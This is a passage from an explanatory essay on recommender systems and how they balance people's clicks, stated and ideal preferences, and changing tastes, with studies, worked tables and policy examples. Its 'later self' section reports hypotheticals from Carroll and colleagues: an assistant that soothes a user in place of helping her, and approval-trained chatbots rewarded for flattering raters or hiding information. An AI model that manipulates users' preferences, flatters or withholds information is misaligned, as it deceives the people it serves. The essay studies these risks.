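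The researchers also simulated a feed that served stated preferences, by choosing the ten tweets each person rated highest from the 20 or so collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. People may want less abuse in general and still be content to read abuse of their opponents.

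This drawback may be partly due to the small selection of tweets. Half came from an algorithm that favoured engagement, and there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones, the feed contained much less hostility toward the other side without showing people more tweets from their own side. That version relies on a judgement about what is good for society as well as each person's own preferences.

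### Recommending what people would ideally read

A service can also try to predict considered preferences directly. For *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train models of both preferences. Given a new person's reactions to 42 of the articles, the models predicted which of the other ten that person would actually most want to read, and which they would ideally most want to read.

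In the main experiment, 6,488 people each received an article recommended on the basis of their predicted actual preferences, one recommended on the basis of their ideal preferences, or a random one. Both personalised recommendations did better than random ones on every measure. The researchers then compared the two among the 2,504 people for whom the models had picked different articles. The scores are on a seven-point scale, except for the share of people who chose the article.

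| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People also said they would pay 19% more per month for the service that used their ideal preferences. This suggests a company might not lose money by giving up some clicks, but the payment was hypothetical and each person saw only one recommendation. Over a year, a service that people approve of but enjoy less could lose them to a rival.

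The results also depend on what "better off" means. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Someone asked whether an article made them "better off" may consider how useful it was but not how much they enjoyed it. After a hard day, Mara could reasonably choose the scandal and not regret it, and a service that always gave her the finance tips would be accused of paternalism.

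### What surveys can add

Satisfaction surveys are the most direct way for a company to learn about people's considered preferences, but they produce far less data than clicks and viewing time. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to decide how much to trust engagement data. If satisfaction rises with the length of a session, the company can rely on viewing time fairly safely. If it rises at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming, and the company should help people stop.

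A company could also ask people how long they want to spend on the app and compare their answers with how long they actually spend. In the model, the difference measures moreishness. But a company shouldn't simply minimise this difference, because it would be zero if nobody used the app.

Surveys also have limits. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points out that people often cannot explain why they like something, so it proposes adding their own reports to behavioural data rather than replacing that data. The timing of a survey also matters. If Mara rates a persuasive video just after watching it, the video may already have influenced her. A system trained to raise that rating could do so by changing her mind, so surveys are a weak safeguard when preferences themselves can change.

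### Before and after a change

Suppose Mara enjoys jazz at 6 out of 10 and finds opera boring, at 2. A service plays her an aria most evenings for six months. She now enjoys opera at 8 and jazz still at 6, and she is glad it happened. Her earlier preferences imply that the service should have kept playing jazz, but her present ones imply that it was right to play opera.

Carroll and colleagues give an example with the same structure but a less happy story. Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. The researchers point out that changing the story but not the mathematics can make the same influence seem desirable. A rule based only on the strength of people's preferences before and after a change therefore can't justify approving of what happened to Mara while condemning what happened to Bob.

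The table applies four possible standards to both cases. It assumes that Mara had wished she liked opera, that Bob had no wish to believe in conspiracies, and that neither would have changed without the system.

| Standard | Mara and opera | Bob and conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self | Bad | Bad |
| The later self | Good | Good |
| The person's preferences about their own preferences | Good | Bad |
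| The change that would have happened anyway | Bad | Bad |

#### The earlier self

If a system judges everything by a person's initial preferences, it gains nothing by changing those preferences, which seems to protect the person from manipulation. But it also prevents the person from changing their mind, a problem Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns at the start what a patient called Charlie approves of. If Charlie approves of unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot keeps encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have begun to question them.

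The result also depends on when the system first learns Bob's preferences. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will act to keep him one. Asking him again every month may not help, because by then he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

#### The later self

People often judge their choices better afterwards. Mara has been bored by opera and has loved it, while her earlier self knew only the boredom. But a system that serves the later self has an incentive to make that self easy to please. In another of the researchers' examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries makes her more satisfied than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

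Carroll and colleagues compare this standard to the usual way of training chatbots on human approval, because raters judge an answer after reading it. The training can therefore reward a chatbot for winning raters over by flattering them or hiding information.

The social theorist Jon Elster described a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if someone has unknowingly adjusted it to the options available. If a service stopped offering folk and Mara lost interest in it, her contentment would be poor evidence that the service was good for her. Elster distinguishes this unknowing adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want something and from learning by trying the alternatives.

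The service could test this distinction by giving Mara the whole catalogue again and seeing what she chooses. If she goes back to folk, she had probably only adapted to its absence. If she keeps choosing opera after hearing plenty of everything else, she has more likely learned to love it. The test isn't conclusive, because an addiction can also persist when other options return.

#### Preferences about preferences

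Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a service cannot tell welcome changes to people's preferences from unwelcome ones without asking which preferences people want to have. A meta-preference is a preference about another preference, as when someone likes a film but wishes they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recipe service that gradually changed that taste would be helping.

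People also have preferences about how they change. Mara might be happy to acquire a taste for opera by choosing to listen to it, but object if a service slipped it into her playlists to sell tickets. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a service could predict how a recommendation would affect someone and ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see.

Of the four standards, only this one separates Mara's case from Bob's, because it uses information that the others don't use. But many people have no view on whether they would like to enjoy opera, and someone who has never loved it can only guess what they would be agreeing to. Consent also requires accurate forecasts of how a person will change, which services mostly don't have. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could also try to change people's meta-preferences and then claim to respect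 them. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences but leave open how easily a recommender could shift them.

#### The change that would have happened anyway

Another approach is to judge the service by the preferences Mara would have developed without it, one of the "safe shifts" that researchers have used as baselines for penalising recommenders. This standard allows her preferences to change, but only in ways that don't depend on the service. If she would never have discovered opera without the service, her evenings of opera score 2 out of 10, however much she now loves them.

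Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter version that forbids the system from having any influence on how a person's preferences change. In most of their examples, the only policy this allows is to do nothing.

Their own proposal is to allow influence only if every version of the person, before and after, considers the result at least as good as having no system. Neither version of Bob could object to a policy that meets this standard. But Mara's earlier self would veto the opera, and in both her case and Bob's, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. The researchers compared eight standards in all, and each one either permitted harmful influence or was too restrictive to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

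### Keeping the mix people already have

Some designs make a standard easier to apply without settling which standard is right. Calibrated recommendation, which Harald Steck of Netflix proposed in 2018, keeps the mix of genres in a list close to the mix in a person's history. It addresses the case where a ranking rule plays Mara only jazz because jazz scores slightly higher than everything else.

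Suppose 70% of Mara's past plays were jazz and 30% were folk, and the service predicts that she will enjoy 81% of the available jazz songs and 70% of the folk songs. Steck's method gives each possible list a score for predicted enjoyment and subtracts a penalty for departing from her usual mix. The penalty is a weight multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes match and grows as they move apart. For a list of ten songs, the figures are:

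| Jazz and folk songs | Expected number she enjoys | Divergence | Score with weight 1 | Score with weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 8.10 | 1.13 | 6.97 | 2.43 |
| 9 and 1 | 7.99 | 0.15 | 7.84 | 7.24 |
| 8 and 2 | 7.88 | 0.03 | 7.85 | 7.74 |
| 7 and 3 | 7.77 | 0 | 7.77 | 7.77 |

(The divergence would be infinite for a list with no folk, so Steck blends a little of the person's usual mix into each list before comparing them. The table uses a blend of 1%.)

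With a weight of 1, the service picks eight jazz songs and two folk songs. With a weight of 5, it reproduces her usual mix exactly, but the expected number of songs she enjoys falls by about a third of a song. In Steck's tests on MovieLens ratings, this kind of reranking made lists match people's histories much more closely, with only a small loss of accuracy.

Calibration treats past behaviour as the standard, so it has the same weakness as serving the earlier self. Mara has never listened to opera, so a perfectly calibrated list would not include any. If an earlier recommender had led her to listen only to jazz, calibration would preserve that too. Calibration also doesn't correct for impulsive choices. If 30% of what she watches is videos that make her angry, a calibrated feed will keep them at 30%.

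### Exploring on purpose

Deliberate exploration, in which a service sometimes recommends things it doesn't expect a person to like best, gives new preferences a chance to appear and can reduce enjoyment only slightly. If the service replaces one jazz song in 20 with an aria, Mara's average enjoyment falls from 6 to 5.8. She can skip the arias if she never warms to opera, and if she comes to like it, she gains a style she enjoys at 8. Because the loss is so small, exploration is easier to defend to her earlier self than six months of nightly opera.

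A service that measures the success of exploration by immediate responses will stop recommending opera to a listener after a few weeks of skips, before she has had time to acquire the taste.

A service also has to decide what counts as success. The short-video platform's bedtime campaign showed this when it raised the late-night use it was meant to reduce. The intervention was very light. The platform ranked the celebrities' reminders higher only until one had appeared in a person's feed, and Luo and colleagues report that about 18% of the treatment group received one, compared with 2% of the control group.

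The researchers describe the campaign as "forced exploration" and argue that it improved the match between people and content. It did so as measured by engagement, but the campaign was meant to help people sleep, and engagement cannot show whether they were glad of the extra viewing. The system had found a preference for viewing and served it at the expense of the preference for sleep that the campaign was meant to support.

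The result also complicates the case for break reminders. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a reminder is an item with little value and little moreishness, so adding some to a very moreish feed should shorten sessions and could leave people better off. But that model assumes the rest of the feed stays the same. On the real platform, the recommender learned from people's responses to the reminders and changed what it showed them next. A company that wants reminders to work may need to exclude those responses from its training data and continue measuring the effects after the campaign ends.

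### Telling the service what you want

Services increasingly let people state their preferences in their own words. In October 2026, Facebook introduced a chatbot prompt for adding or removing interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Someone could ask for more local news and fewer disaster videos, which would be hard to express through clicks. Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session, but that it combines these instructions with the signals it already uses (Trattner, 2026, *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*).

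Mara may ask for no more true crime and then watch a true-crime video at midnight. She may have changed her mind, given in to an impulse, or opened a link from a friend. If the service counts her request as 20 skips and each completed video cancels one skip, the request has no effect after she finishes 20 videos from her friend. Her behaviour has then overruled her stated preference, though she never withdrew the request and the service never told her it had stopped applying.

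A system that ignores users' requests can distress them. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a case from a 2023 Panoptykon Foundation report, in which Facebook kept showing upsetting medical content to someone with health anxiety who had repeatedly asked for less of it.

Trattner argues that an explicit removal or pause should last for its stated period unless the person deliberately changes it. A softer request to "show less" could remain one signal among others, as long as the service explains this. Removing a subject from recommendations should not affect the accounts a person follows, and the service should say what it will recommend instead. Researchers could test whether an excluded subject returns before the period ends, and whether "show less" reduces how often a subject appears.

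This approach suits a conflict between impulse and reflection, because it lets Mara decide in advance and holds the service to her decision. It works less well if her tastes have really changed. If an instruction never expires, someone who blocked opera at 20 might never find out that she would love it at 40.

An expiry date is one compromise. Meta already lets people pause suggested posts for 30 days, according to its *User Control*. On its Threads network, a request to the algorithm lasts three days, PPC Land reports in *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Three days is enough to follow a sports tournament but not to give up a habit. A service could instead ask Mara once a year whether she still wants the block. Asking every time she watched a related video would reach her when her impulse was strongest.

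The hardest cases involve two conflicting explicit instructions. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Putting instructions ahead of behaviour doesn't resolve this case, because both requests are instructions. The assistant could make Alice wait a day before cancelling a commitment, which gives a passing craving time to fade but still lets her change her mind.

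### A feed without a profile

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives people a blunter control. Trattner explains that Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how people can influence those factors.

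The option without profiling mainly addresses the conflict between impulse and considered preference. Mara can decide, in a calm moment, that she doesn't want her past clicks to determine what she sees. A chronological feed of followed accounts is one way to recommend without profiling, so the Twitter study gives some idea of the trade-off. People liked the political tweets in the chronological feed more than those the algorithm chose, but they liked the chronological feed's tweets as a whole slightly less. A list of the most popular videos also needs no profile, but it could be just as hard to stop watching as a personalised one.

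The law does less about preferences that change over time. Neither article requires a full reset, which would let someone start again without their old profile. European guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete and permanent resets, but the guidelines are voluntary. A reset also helps only temporarily if the service goes back to learning from behaviour. Instagram's reset works this way, so if someone uses it to escape a bad habit but slips back, the old recommendations can return within a few evenings.
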